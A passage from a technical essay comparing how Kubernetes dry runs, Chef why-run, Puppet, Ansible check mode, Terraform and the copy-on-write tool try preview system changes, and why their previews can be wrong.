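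With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl` sends the real request with the parameter `dryRun=All`. The server fills in defaults, merges the request with any existing object, and runs validation and admission as usual. According to *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design document for this feature, the storage layer then reports success without saving anything, and the server returns the finished object. A dry run that tries to create an object that already exists fails just as the real request would. It also requires the same permissions as the real request, so a reviewer who may not change a Deployment cannot preview a change to it this way.

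Unlike a Terraform provider, the API server doesn't need a separate function to predict the result, because it runs nearly all the code that the real request would run. This leaves much less room for the preview and the stored object to differ, but it doesn't remove every difference. Kubernetes' *API Overview* promises only a response "as close as possible" to the real one and warns engineers not to rely on certain values:

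| Field | Why it may differ in the real request |
|---|---|
| Name, if the engineer asked for a generated one | The server adds a random ending |
| Unique ID (UID) | The server generates it at random |
| Creation and deletion times | The real request happens later |
| Resource version | It identifies the saved version of the object, and a dry run saves nothing |
| Addresses and ports that the server assigns to a Service, an object that gives a group of pods a stable address | The server may choose others |
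| Any field that a mutating admission controller sets | The controller may choose another value |

The last row is broad. A webhook that always adds the same label will give the same result twice, but one that adds a random password won't, and the server can't distinguish between them. Terraform would mark such a value as unknown. A dry run can return an ordinary-looking value that the real request won't reproduce, which can mislead an engineer who doesn't know to ignore it. KEP-576 proposed leaving the UID and the generated name empty, which is closer to marking them unknown, but the current documentation warns that these values will likely differ between the dry run and the real request. These differences matter less for updates, because an existing object keeps its name, UID and creation time.

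### Webhooks with side effects

A webhook can also change things outside the object it receives. Suppose one adds every new pod to an inventory in an outside database. If it did this during a dry run, the preview would leave the inventory listing a pod that never existed. Built-in admission controllers had the same problem. For example, the one that enforces quotas updates the amount still available as it handles requests, so KEP-576 had to make it recognise dry runs.

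The API server cannot determine what a webhook does by inspecting it, so it relies on the `sideEffects` field declared in each webhook's configuration. `None` means that the webhook never changes anything besides the object in the request. `NoneOnDryRun` means that it may make other changes, but not when the request is marked as a dry run. If a dry-run request would reach a webhook that has declared neither value, the server rejects the whole request without calling that webhook, as Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains.

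This has stopped engineers from previewing simple changes. In 2020, a Red Hat tester tried a server-side dry run of a one-container pod on a test build of OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. The server rejected it because a webhook from Amazon "does not support dry run". The dry run had worked in the previous release only because that release did not register the webhook. In the forum thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of Elastic's search software got the same error from a webhook whose side effects were listed as "Unknown". An older version of the configuration format allowed that value, but according to Red Hat's reference, the current version allows only `None` and `NoneOnDryRun` for new webhooks.

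If the server skipped these webhooks, the preview might lack their edits or show an object that they would reject. Refusing the request is safer, much like Terraform's refusal to plan an unknown number of servers. However, the server does not verify the declaration, so a webhook that declares `None` but writes to a database will do so during every preview. A webhook with `NoneOnDryRun` has to behave differently during a dry run, so a bug in it could make the previewed object differ from the stored one.

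### What `kubectl diff` compares

A finished object can be hundreds of lines long, and the engineer usually wants to see only what changed. `kubectl diff` fetches the current object from the server, requests a server-side dry run of the new version, and compares the two. Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020) says the designers also tried comparisons with the engineer's file and with the file she last applied. They chose to compare the current object with the future one because this shows the changes that will happen on the cluster.

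Somebody else might change the object between the fetch and the dry run, and the diff would then mix their change with hers. To prevent this, `kubectl` includes the resource version it fetched in the dry-run request. The object can still change between the diff and the real `apply`. The API server will reject the update with a "409 Conflict" error in that case, but only if the engineer includes the resource version she reviewed in the real request.

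The preview is weaker when engineers apply several objects at once, as most do, because `kubectl` sends a separate request for each object. Suppose a file creates a namespace, which is a named section of the cluster, and then a Deployment inside it. In the real run, the namespace exists by the time the Deployment arrives, but the preview never saves the namespace, so the server rejects the Deployment. In the notation used earlier, the second dry run computes f₂(s), while the real run will produce f₂(f₁(s)). The engineer can at least see this error, but if the first object only affected how the server filled in the second, the diff could be wrong without any warning.

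The diff can also leave out deletions. `kubectl apply` has a pruning mode that deletes objects no longer in the engineer's files, but `kubectl diff` shows those deletions only if she adds `--prune` there too, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl diff* reference page.

### One changed line

Kubernetes' *Deployments* works through an example with three pods that run the web server nginx. The engineer changes the image from version 1.14.2 to 1.16.1. In simplified form, `kubectl diff` would show this:

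```
-  generation: 1
+  generation: 2
...
-        image: nginx:1.14.2
+        image: nginx:1.16.1
```

The generation is a counter that the server increments whenever the desired state changes. Both new values are correct, and nothing else in the stored desired state will change.

After she applies the change, the Deployment controller finds that the template for the pods has changed. It creates a new ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a given number of identical pods running. Another controller creates the pods for that ReplicaSet, the scheduler assigns each pod to a node, and a program on the node downloads the image and starts the container. The event log in the documentation shows how the Deployment controller shifts the pods from the old ReplicaSet to the new one:

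| Seconds since the rollout began | Pods wanted in old ReplicaSet | Pods wanted in new ReplicaSet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Within ten seconds, the controllers have created a ReplicaSet and three pods, removed three other pods, and scaled the old ReplicaSet down to zero, but the diff shows none of these changes.

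A dry run leaves out what the controllers would do because they react to stored objects, and a dry run stores nothing. In the documentation for Knative, a system for running web services on Kubernetes, *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* lists these limitations: controllers do not act, no pods start, and nothing contacts external systems.

A dry run from each controller would not fill the gap. The Deployment controller removes an old pod only when enough new ones are available, so its later steps depend on what it observes during the rollout. The scheduler's choice of node depends on which nodes have room when the pod arrives. A colleague may also update the same Deployment halfway through, in which case the controller abandons the first rollout and starts another. The four conditions for an exact preview hold fairly well until the object is stored, but not afterwards.

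The diff can therefore look just as clean before a rollout that fails. If the engineer types `nginx:1.161` by mistake, the server accepts it, as it would any correctly formed image name. The first new pod then fails to download the image, and the rollout stops with three old pods running and one new pod stuck. The diff was still exact, because the Deployment now contains `nginx:1.161`. By default, Kubernetes reports the stalled rollout but doesn't undo it.

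Some failures come from checks that the dry run seems to include. Admission enforces quotas, but a quota on pods applies when a controller tries to create a pod, not when the engineer submits the Deployment. The documentation shows a Deployment that the server accepted, followed by an "exceeded quota" error for one of its pods. Similarly, Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* says that the mode that blocks unsafe pods applies only to the pods themselves. A separate mode checks the template inside a Deployment and warns the engineer, so if administrators turn it on, the preview can show this problem before any pod is created. That check works because everything it needs is already in the object, whereas no similar check could tell the engineer whether a node will have room ten seconds later.

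### Whether reviewers can infer the rest

In the nginx example, an experienced engineer mostly doesn't need a preview of the controllers, because she knows what they do. By default, at most 25% of the pods may be unavailable during an update, and Kubernetes may create at most 25% extra. For three pods, each limit comes to 0.75. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, the first limit rounds down to zero and the second rounds up to one. A successful rollout will therefore replace all three pods while keeping at least three available and having at most four in total, not counting pods that are still shutting down. She can't predict the new pods' names or nodes, but she rarely needs to.

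But the reviewer has to predict this using rules that the diff doesn't show. If the engineer changes `replicas` from 3 to 4, the diff is just as short, but the controllers add one pod and keep the existing ones. If she adds a label to the Deployment itself, they replace no pods, but if she adds the same label to the pod template a few lines down, they replace all of them.

Even a reader with a good model can miss how several rules combine. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim et al., 2023) collected 16 failures caused by such interactions. In one, a Deployment of six pods ran on three nodes in two zones, and its rules allowed pod counts to differ by at most one between any two nodes and between any two zones. The first zone had two nodes, with two pods and one pod, and the second had a single node with two pods. The scheduler could not place the sixth pod. Adding it to the first zone would have made the zones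 four and two, while adding it to the second would have put three pods on one node when another had only one. An engineer who raised this Deployment from five replicas to six would see one reasonable-looking line in the diff and would need to know how the nodes were divided into zones to find the problem.

In another case, the scheduler treated the spreading rules as preferences, while a second controller, which removes badly placed pods, treated them as strict. The second controller evicted pods, the Deployment controller replaced them, and the scheduler again placed the replacements where they broke the rules. The cycle never ended, so a preview had no final state to show.

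`kubectl diff` could have shown at least one of the collected failures. In that case, users applied a file that no longer specified the number of replicas, and the number fell to the default of one. If the previous file had specified three, the diff would show the drop from three to one, because the server fills in defaults before storing the object.

Liu and colleagues chose these cases because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a reviewer's inference fails. But it can fail even in very small clusters. Three nodes and six pods were enough to reproduce any of the eight failures the group modelled. The reply is reasonable for routine rollouts with a correct image and spare capacity, but much weaker where autoscalers, quotas or placement rules are involved, and a reviewer can't tell from the diff which situation she is in.

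A program can do some of this reasoning for her. Kivi, built by Liu and colleagues, models six controllers and searches through the possible orders of their actions and outside events. Given a cluster's configuration and a requirement, such as a minimum number of pods, it looks for a sequence that breaks the requirement. It took less than 100 seconds for most of the test cases and at most 25 minutes for the rest, and it found two new problems in the code of one controller. It is this fast because it checks small versions of the cluster first. This relies on the assumption that any failure that can happen can happen at a small scale, so a clean result is not a proof. When Kivi does find a failure, the engineer learns that the controllers could cause it after a change, but not whether they will.

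## CFEngine, Puppet, Chef and Ansible: declared resources with wrong dry runs

CFEngine, Puppet, Chef and Ansible configure a machine's packages, files, user accounts and services. Engineers declare the state each resource should be in, and all four tools offer a dry run. Yet the dry run can be wrong even if nothing fails, nobody else changes the machine, and every resource works as intended.

### Test, then correct

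If an engineer declares that a web server package should be present and its service should be running, the tool checks each resource in turn and corrects it if it isn't in the declared state. O'Meara, who worked at Opscode (later renamed Chef), described CFEngine, Puppet and Chef this way in the slides for his 2012 talk. Engineers call this approach convergence, because each run should bring the machine closer to the declaration, and a run on a machine that already matches should change nothing.

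In a dry run, the tool does the tests but skips the corrections, so on a new machine it tests the service while the package is still missing. A real run would have installed the package before that test.

In the notation used earlier, let resource *i* have a test t_i and a correction c_i. Its effect function f_i leaves the state alone if the test passes and applies c_i if it fails. A real run starts from s₀ and passes through s₁ = f₁(s₀), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. The two modes then differ in one place:

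- The real run corrects resource *i* if t_i fails in s_{i−1}.
- The dry run lists resource *i* if t_i fails in s₀.

The two modes agree up to and including the first failed test, because the tool has corrected nothing before then and s_{i−1} is still s₀. From the next resource on, the dry run is still testing s₀, which the real run will have changed by that point.

A dry run that lists no changes is therefore exact, provided that the tests themselves change nothing and the machine stays the same until the real run. O'Meara's slides recommend using dry runs this way for verification, since the machine is as declared if and only if every test passes. Some tests can give a different result a minute later, such as those the slides mention that check processor load, memory or disk space, or search for other machines.

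In the abstract of the talk, O'Meara suspected that dry runs become steadily less reliable the further a machine is from its declared state. He thought engineers could mostly trust a dry run on a machine that was 99% configured, while one on an unconfigured machine would be "made up of lies and failure". This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the errors come from later tests that depend on pending changes, rather than from the amount of unfinished work. A single such change can ruin a dry run, even though one with a hundred missing files in unrelated places can be perfect.

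### O'Meara's experiment

In December 2012, six months after the talk, O'Meara published an experiment on his blog. He gave CFEngine, Puppet and Chef a small policy each, did a dry run of each policy, and then ran it for real.

| Tool | What the dry run predicted | What the real run did |
|---|---|---|
| CFEngine | One `echo` command would run | Two `echo` commands ran |
| Puppet | A file system would be unmounted | Puppet unmounted it and also created three files |
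| Chef | Four resources would change | Five resources changed |

The Puppet result is the easiest to understand. Mounting a file system at a directory makes its files appear there and hides whatever the directory held before. A file resource can pass its test while the file system is mounted and fail after the unmount, because the path now leads to the underlying directory, where the file doesn't exist. Puppet then creates the missing file, as the declaration requires. Judging by its dry run, this machine was one small change away from its declared state, so the prediction would have rated highly under O'Meara's rule of thumb.

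The three policies show that a dry run can omit whole changes without warning, and that the problem isn't limited to one product. They are a counterexample to a contributor's claim in *Questions to ask Yourself*, an online discussion of these tools, that Puppet's simulation mode gives a "complete list" of what needs to be done. Because the policies were written to demonstrate the problem, they aren't evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

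A dry run can also predict actions that the real run doesn't take. One recipe in O'Meara's slides mounts a file system at `/srv/gibson`, declares the contents of a text file inside it, and emails that file whenever Chef changes it. If the file system isn't mounted yet, a dry run finds no text file and predicts both a new file and an email. But if the file already exists on the unmounted file system with the right contents, the real run mounts the file system, leaves the file unchanged, and sends no email.

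### Chef's why-run mode

Chef's developers had expected this problem before they built a dry run. Adam Jacob wrote in the 2009 thread *Dry-run / no-op mode* that a dry run was possible but likely to "tell you lies". His example was a recipe that adds a new software repository, refreshes the machine's list of available packages, and installs a package from that repository. A dry run doesn't add the repository, so it probably can't find the package, and the failure may spread to later resources.

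Chef nevertheless added a dry-run mode, called why-run, in version 10.14 in September 2012. In the release announcement, Chef acknowledged that a simple dry run cannot determine the state of a service whose package is missing, and described a partial fix. If why-run cannot find the command that checks a service, it assumes that an earlier resource would have installed the command and that the service would not be running, so it predicts that Chef will start the service. This prediction affects the rest of the preview, because starting a service often triggers actions on other resources.

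Jacob explained the design in the mailing-list thread *DevOps withdrawals!* (2012). Each Chef resource includes the preconditions it needs to work. When one is missing, why-run assumes it would have been met and prints that assumption with the prediction, so the engineer can judge whether it is reasonable. For example, why-run might print that Chef would start the service `foo`, which does not exist yet but presumably comes from a package.

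The assumption is usually sensible, but Jacob himself asked what happens if the package `foo` doesn't install a service called `foo`. In that case, or if the engineer mistypes the name, why-run predicts a successful start but the real run fails. On some Linux distributions, installing a server package also starts its service, so the real run has nothing left to start. The printed assumption helps in all of these cases, but only if the engineer reads it and knows the package well enough to spot the mistake.

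Why-run treats guards differently, executing them on the machine as it is, on the assumption that they are safe. A guard is a condition, often a shell command, attached to a resource. Chef skips the resource if the condition isn't met.

Chef's *Why “Why-Run” Mode Is Considered Harmful*, a later post on the company's blog, gives an example with two resources. The first installs `httpd`, the Apache web server. The second runs a script, `letsencrypt.sh`, but only if the command `rpm -q httpd` finds the package on the machine. If `httpd` is missing at the start, the runs go like this:

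| | First why-run | First real run | Next why-run | Next real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package `httpd` | Would install | Installs | No change | No change |
| Guard `rpm -q httpd` | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Script `letsencrypt.sh` | Would skip | Runs | Would run | Runs |

The first why-run predicts only one of the two changes the real run makes. The change it misses is probably the more important one, since the script's name suggests it requests a security certificate from an outside organisation. The next why-run is correct because `httpd` is now present when it executes the guard.

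Chef's developers could write a reasonable guess into the service resource because they know what a service is and what normally has to exist before one can start. They couldn't do the same for guards, because a guard can be any command. Predicting that `rpm -q httpd` will succeed requires knowing that the command checks for the httpd package and that the earlier resource will install it. The engineer sees this connection immediately, but the recipe doesn't include it in a form that Chef can use.

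Chef could instead mark the guard's result as unknown. But a shell command can read anything on the machine, so after the first predicted change Chef would have to mark every later guard as unknown, including the many that the change doesn't affect. On a new machine, it would mark almost the whole recipe as unknown.

### The case against why-run

The later post advises customers to stop using why-run altogether. One reason is the missed script, and another is that a dry run can do damage. One customer ran why-run every night on its production servers, some of which had a faulty version of systemd, the program that manages services on Linux. The faulty version occasionally locked up when queried about which services were running. Why-run had to make this query, and the customer had enough servers that this caused an outage on several of them every night. The release announcement also warned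 that some engineers might have written guards that change the system, in which case why-run would make those changes.

The company also objected to using why-run for audits. Why-run checks only declared resources, and auditors usually want a separate program or team to check the work of the one that made the changes. For previewing changes, the post recommends trying a recipe on a test machine. This had become much easier since 2009 because virtual machines and containers were now quick to create, and there were tools for testing recipes inside them.

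This advice is good for new machines and large changes, where why-run works worst, but less convincing for small changes to machines that are already running. In the 2009 thread, a user called Jon Stuart gave an example of a small change. Chef manages the address of a data store, and the configuration files of several applications take the address from one shared setting. He moves the store to a pair of machines behind a single new address and updates the setting. He has forgotten that the monitoring and backup files use it too, so both now point at the device in front of the store. A preview of the new files would show him the mistake, but a test environment might not, because people may not back up the test copy of the store.

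A dry run can be accurate in Stuart's case because Chef computes those files from a setting it already has, which no earlier resource changes. Stuart wrote that he would accept a preview that was "sometimes inaccurate" if it saved him from his own errors. *Using why-run mode to find out what a recipe might do*, a chapter in a Chef handbook, takes a similar position. It warns that why-run "will never be accurate for a complete run" but suggests it to engineers who build up a recipe step by step. If they add each new resource at the end and everything before it already matches its declared state, only the new resource's test can fail, and no later resource's preview depends on the result.

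The company said it would consider removing why-run from a future major version. As of July 2026, the documentation for version 19 still includes it, with the same assumptions about services and guards. The documentation warns that why-run does not replace a test environment, but the section on the mode, unlike the blog post, does not advise against it and presents it as a way to find complexity and dependencies. The same page says why-run does "everything except modify the system", but later acknowledges that a guard might modify it.

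### Ansible's check mode

In Chef's example, the dry run had an outdated answer to a question. In Ansible, it may have no answer at all.

Ansible calls its list of tasks a playbook. Each task uses a module, a small program for one kind of job, such as installing a package or editing a file. Ansible calls its dry run "check mode". According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that support check mode report the changes they would have made, while the others do nothing and report nothing. A task can also save, or "register", its result in a variable that later tasks can use in their conditions.

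The thread *variables in "--check" mode* discusses a playbook for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software. One task saves the list of installed Jenkins plug-ins in a variable, and a later task installs each plug-in that isn't on the list. If check mode skips the first task, the variable has no list, and Ansible can't evaluate the second task's condition. The engineer gets an error, although both tasks would have worked in a real run.

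A reply in the forum copy of the thread recommends that she make the second task first check whether the list exists. This removes the error, but Ansible then skips the second task too, so the preview leaves out the plug-ins. Somebody else proposed that check mode should not evaluate such conditions. Another user objected that this would be confusing and would break many existing playbooks.

A better solution for this playbook is to mark the first task with `check_mode: false`, which makes Ansible run it even during a dry run. This is safe because listing plug-ins changes nothing, and it gives the second task a real list. It still doesn't help on a new machine, where an earlier task hasn't installed Jenkins yet and there is nothing to list. The engineer also has to decide whether the task is safe. Ansible's example of the setting is a task that "will always make changes to the system", so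 an engineer who starts a dry run of somebody else's playbook may change the machine.

Ansible also sets a variable, `ansible_check_mode`, to true during a dry run. Engineers use it in their playbooks to skip tasks or ignore errors that would otherwise stop the preview. The preview then finishes, but it describes a slightly different playbook from the one that will run.

As of November 2025, Ansible's documentation still included these limits. It describes check mode as "just a simulation" that gives no output for tasks whose conditions use registered variables, and recommends it for playbooks that configure one machine at a time. Check mode would be more useful if it listed those conditional tasks as undecided, because readers of a long preview now have to notice for themselves that a task is missing.

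### Why Terraform mostly escapes

Terraform also handles resources in order, and its earlier resources also change things that later ones need. A dependency graph alone doesn't explain why Terraform gives better previews, because Puppet builds one too. In the *DevOps withdrawals!* thread, one participant suggested that Puppet's graph made its dry run different from Chef's, and Jacob replied that the difficulty isn't how a tool arranges its resources. O'Meara's result for Puppet supports Jacob.

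Terraform's graph contains more information than Puppet's. In Puppet, an engineer can declare that a service requires a package, so that Puppet installs the package first. The declaration doesn't specify what the package will change or which part of that change the service will use. In Terraform, the load balancer's target refers to the server's address, which sets the order and also identifies the exact field that one resource takes from the other. If the address is unknown, Terraform can mark the target's address as unknown without marking its port. It doesn't have to treat every later field as uncertain, as Chef would have to treat every later guard.

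A second reason is when the tool decides what to do. Chef tests each resource again during the real run and acts on the new result, whatever the dry run showed. Terraform decides during planning, and the apply may fill in unknown values but must not contradict known ones.

This matters when a configuration has an undeclared dependency. Suppose a company's configuration adds a third web server. It also looks up all servers labelled `web` and writes their names into a monitoring list, but the lookup doesn't refer to the new server or declare a dependency on it. Terraform does the lookup while planning, finds two servers, and plans no change to the list. The apply then creates the third server and leaves the list alone. The next plan shows the third name being added. Both previews are exact, but the list is incomplete until the second plan is applied. A Chef recipe with the same undeclared dependency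 could create the server, find it in the search, and update the list in one run, but the dry run beforehand would have left out the change to the list.

An engineer who mainly wants a working system with little effort may prefer Chef's behaviour, while one who has to approve each change in advance will prefer Terraform's. Terraform's previews can also miss effects, because resources can affect each other inside the cloud service, as when one route table overrides another. But most Terraform resources are separate objects with their own fields, whereas packages, scripts and configuration files share one machine.

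### Order, closure and models

Researchers had been trying to make the result of a change predictable since before Puppet, Chef and Ansible existed. Each approach they proposed removes a different obstacle to an exact preview.

Traugott and Brown wanted engineers to make changes in a fixed order. One of their examples is a colleague's accident. He wanted to clean out a directory that normally had the development team's source code mounted on top of it, so he first tried to unmount the source code. The command failed because somebody was using the directory. While he was working on that, he was paged, and when he came back he went straight to the deletion. This would have been safe if the unmount had succeeded, but because it hadn't, he deleted the source code, which nobody had backed up for some time.

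Writing down the dependencies between changes would not always prevent such surprises. Traugott and Brown cite Jeffrey D'Amelia and John Hart, who analysed thousands of Red Hat Linux packages and found that installation order can matter even when the packages list no dependency on each other. Finding these interactions takes a lot of expert work, and D'Amelia and Hart thought they had found only a small fraction of them.

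Traugott and Brown therefore recommend not trying to find them. Their tool, ISconf, records every change to a class of machines since the first installation. Engineers try each new change on a test machine, and ISconf repeats the changes in the same order on the production machines. Nobody needs to know any of the functions f_i above, because engineers can learn the outcome on one machine by looking at another that started from the same state and went through the same list of changes.

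This requires the machines to be identical, including the files that nobody manages. If an engineer changes a machine by hand, Traugott and Brown would rebuild it from the record, which they say takes ten minutes to two hours. Their evidence is mostly their own experience with a tool they designed, and they say much of the theory still has to be proved. Traugott reports that users of convergent tools were hard to persuade, because many saw a fixed order as a constraint to avoid.

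Chef's dry runs are wrong even though it applies resources in the order the engineer wrote them. Jacob said in 2009 that, from the same starting state and inputs, a faulty recipe will always fail in the same way. A fixed order makes a trial on a test machine informative, since the production run will repeat it. But it doesn't make a dry run accurate, because the dry run skips the corrections. This fits the company's later advice to test recipes and give up on why-run.

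In *Seeking Closure in an Open World*, Couch, Hart and colleagues (2003) instead wanted to restrict the system until its behaviour became predictable. They define a closure as a "domain of semantic predictability", a part of a system in which each configuration command has a documented and lasting effect on behaviour. A closure consists of the conditions it needs, the operations it permits, its channels to other closures, and a map from each operation to its resulting behaviour. The map holds only if people meet the conditions and use only the permitted operations and channels.

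Closures are meant partly to prevent what Couch and colleagues call latent variables, facts about a system that nobody notices until they cause a failure. In their example, the manufacturer of a network card in a Linux server made no difference until somebody added a second card of the same kind and a known bug began to send data through the wrong card. The mounted file system in O'Meara's Puppet policy could be another latent variable. A declaration for a text file doesn't mention which file system the file is on, and the omission makes no difference until something unmounts that file system.

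Closures have drawbacks. The simplest one that Couch and colleagues know of is the rule "Never delete a dynamic library" (code that several programs share). It uses up disk space but guarantees that no program loses a library it needs. To close off a whole web server, they would stop users from logging in and running commands on it. They argue from examples, don't measure how much more predictable their closures are, and accept that closing everything isn't practical. *Modeling Next Generation Configuration Management Tools* (Burgess and Couch, 2006) later compared closures with other models of configuration. The 2003 paper matters for previews because it points out that a closed model depends on what people are allowed to do to the machine. No declaration language can make the map correct if anyone can log in and delete a library.

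*Rehearsal*, the tool by Shambaugh and colleagues, places no new restrictions on the machine and uses a model of the file system to supply the missing functions. It mainly checks whether a Puppet manifest gives the same result in every order that the declared dependencies allow. The same functions could also correct a dry run, because a tool could compute s₁ = f₁(s₀) and test the second resource in s₁ instead of s₀.

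Their manifest that requires Go to be present and Perl to be absent shows the benefit. Suppose a machine has Perl but not Go, and Puppet removes Perl first. An ordinary dry run would correctly list two changes, removing Perl and installing Go, but it would not show that installing Go also reinstalls Perl, so the machine ends up with both. The composed functions would show this before the run, and would also show that the next run will remove Perl again, along with Go.

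The answer is only as accurate as the functions. Rehearsal's model has no unmount operation, so someone would have to extend it to handle O'Meara's Puppet policy. Chef's example is harder. A developer could model the guard `rpm -q httpd` by hand, since it only checks whether a package is installed, but she couldn't model `letsencrypt.sh` in general. A script can contain loops, which Rehearsal's programs exclude, and this one may depend on the reply of a server outside the file-system model.

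## try: previewing any command by running it on a copy

An engineer can find out which files `letsencrypt.sh` changes without modeling the script. She can run it on a copy of her files, compare the copy with the original, and keep or discard the changes. The Linux command `try` does this for most shell commands. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to control programs whose inner workings the user doesn't know.

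One of their examples is a script that a language model might write to clean up the directory it is in:

```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The quoted part should produce the path of the script's directory. But if the engineer starts the script with `sh delete.sh`, the `cd` fails and the quoted part is empty. The command becomes `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything she has permission to delete. `make -n` would only print the line. `try sh delete.sh` leaves the real directories in place, lists `/home` and `/etc` among the deletions, and asks whether to apply them.

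### From the copy to the commit

Copying a whole disk before every command would take too long, so `try` uses copy-on-write, in which the system copies a file only when a program first changes it. The project's README, binpash's *try*, shows the command `try pip3 install libdash`, which installs a small Python package. The run goes like this:

1. `try` creates a temporary directory. Inside it, each top-level directory of the machine, such as `/home` or `/usr`, gets an empty counterpart called the upper layer.
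2. `try` enters a new set of namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of resources such as user accounts, running processes and mounted file systems. Inside them the engineer counts as the administrator, so `try` can mount file systems without real administrator rights.
3. OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel, combines each real directory with its upper layer. When a program opens a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper layer first and in the real directory second.
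4. `try` starts `pip3` with the combined directories as its file system. `pip3` downloads a 254 kB file and writes the package into the engineer's home directory, but OverlayFS puts the new files in the upper layer. If `pip3` changed an existing file, OverlayFS would copy it to the upper layer first. If `pip3` deleted one, OverlayFS would add a marker, called a whiteout, that hides the real file.
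5. `pip3` reports that it has installed libdash 0.3.1. `try` then lists the files in the upper layer, starting with `ast.py` and `_dash.py`, and asks whether to commit them.
6. If the engineer agrees, `try` moves each file from the upper layer to its real location and deletes any real file that has a whiteout. If she refuses, her home directory stays as it was.

In the earlier notation, `try` finds f(s) by running f on the copy, and the preview lists the files in which f(s) differs from s. This removes two of the four conditions for an exact preview, because `try` needs neither an effect function for the command nor steps fixed in advance. For example, if a script deletes whichever files fail some check, it has already run that check on the copy by the time the engineer reads the list.

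The same method works for a sequence of commands. `-N` saves the changes under a name instead of committing them, and `-L` runs the next command on top of them. Lamprou and colleagues use this to compile a C file in one run and link the result in the next, although the compiled file isn't on the real disk yet. The second run computes f₂(f₁(s)), which Chef's dry run can't do because it skips the first change.

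`try` still depends on a closed resource model, but one that covers files rather than commands. Whatever the command does, the upper layer can contain only new files, new versions of existing files, and deletions. It lists what certain paths should contain, so committing it is much like applying a declaration, even though the engineer typed an imperative command.

### Why try runs the command

Working out a script's effects from its text would be safer than running it, but no program can do this for every script. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

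For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a script will delete `report.txt`. Given any calculation that touches no files, we could write a script that performs it and then deletes `report.txt`. The script would delete the file only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that. Asking the checker only to confirm a guess doesn't help. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem both for tools that find true statements about a program and for tools that check a given statement.

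The theorem rules out a procedure that accepts every program, always finishes and is always right. We can still work out what `rm report.txt` does, and the theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently restricted languages, such as the one in *Rehearsal*, whose programs have no loops. An analyser can also give approximate answers. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that undecidability makes some approximation necessary. A cautious analyser can report that a script might delete `report.txt` whenever it can't exclude the possibility. This is safe, but for a complicated script the analyser might have to report the same about every file on the machine, which would be as useless as a plan in which every value is unknown.

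`try` isn't guaranteed to finish, so if the command runs forever, the engineer never gets a complete list. In return, it works for any language and only has to cover one starting state, which is all a preview needs. (Strictly, Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has far too many possible states for a checker to search them all.) Running `letsencrypt.sh` also gets the server's reply, which no analysis of the script could find, regardless of Rice's theorem, because the reply isn't in the script.

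### The evaluation

Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 workloads, in five groups, with and without `try`, then compared checksums of the entire file system. With the changes committed, the files matched those of an ordinary run in all 25 cases. The researchers also timed the workloads in Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and included the time needed to copy files in and out.

| Workloads | Time with `try`, relative to the ordinary run | Speed relative to Docker |
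|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times | 1.3 to 225.7 times as fast |
| Shell programs with many dependent steps | 1.0 to 1.7 times | 1.1 to 18.7 times as fast |
| Git repositories with harmful hooks | 1.0 to 1.3 times | 1.4 to 4.2 times as fast |
| Commands that have their own dry run | 4.9 to 82.6 times (relative to that dry run) | 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast |
| Unix utilities, with their file accesses recorded | 1.7 to 8.3 times | 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast |

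The fourth group, `git clean`, `patch`, `rename`, `rsync` and `stow`, is the most direct test of `try` as a preview. Lamprou and colleagues ran each command once with its own dry run and once with `try -n`, which discards the changes. The two reports were the same for three of the five commands. The dry run built into `rename` reports that `a` becomes `b`, while `try` reports that `a` disappears and `b` appears. With the `--log-file` option, the dry run built into `rsync` left effects out of the log file, and `try` reported them all. The large slowdowns in this group matter little in practice, since the average time rose from 0.03 to 0.26 seconds.

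The first group is less convincing. Lamprou and colleagues describe its five scripts as "risky or cryptic" suggestions from language models, but the scripts update timestamps, compress files, search for text files, filter a log and sort a book. The 225.7 comes from the search for text files, which changes nothing on disk, so `try` has almost nothing to do while Docker still has to set up and remove a container. The checksums are strong evidence that `try` captures and commits changes to files correctly, but they can't detect differences in anything other than files.

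Lamprou and colleagues also list cases in which a command behaves differently inside `try`. A process there can't switch to another user or work on other users' files, so an installation that creates a user account may go wrong. It also can't send signals to processes outside, so it can't use one to make a running web server reload its settings. These limits matter for configuring machines, because many resources in Chef and Puppet are accounts and services. Because the engineer counts as the administrator inside the namespaces, programs can also ignore write protection that would stop them outside, and `npm`, a package installer, may behave differently. In a harmless example from the README's transcript, `pip3` warns against running it as the root user, although the files go into an ordinary user's home directory. In all these cases, `try` runs a slightly different f from the one the engineer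 wants to preview.

A long list is hard to review even when it is correct. In another of the README's examples, the Rust installer leaves 1.2 GB in the upper layer. Lamprou and colleagues provide an add-on that passes the list to a language model for a summary, which is faster to review, but the engineer no longer reads the exact preview. Users told the team that they often discarded a run because the command had written outside the expected directory or changed more files than expected, and both problems can be noticed without reading the list closely.

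### Blocking writes and reporting success

A simpler method is to run the command but block its changes. Weidmann's *maybe* (2016–2017) intercepts each request that a program makes to the operating system. If the request would change a file, `maybe` records it, cancels it and returns a success code to the program. At the end it shows the recorded operations and lets the user rerun the command without interception.

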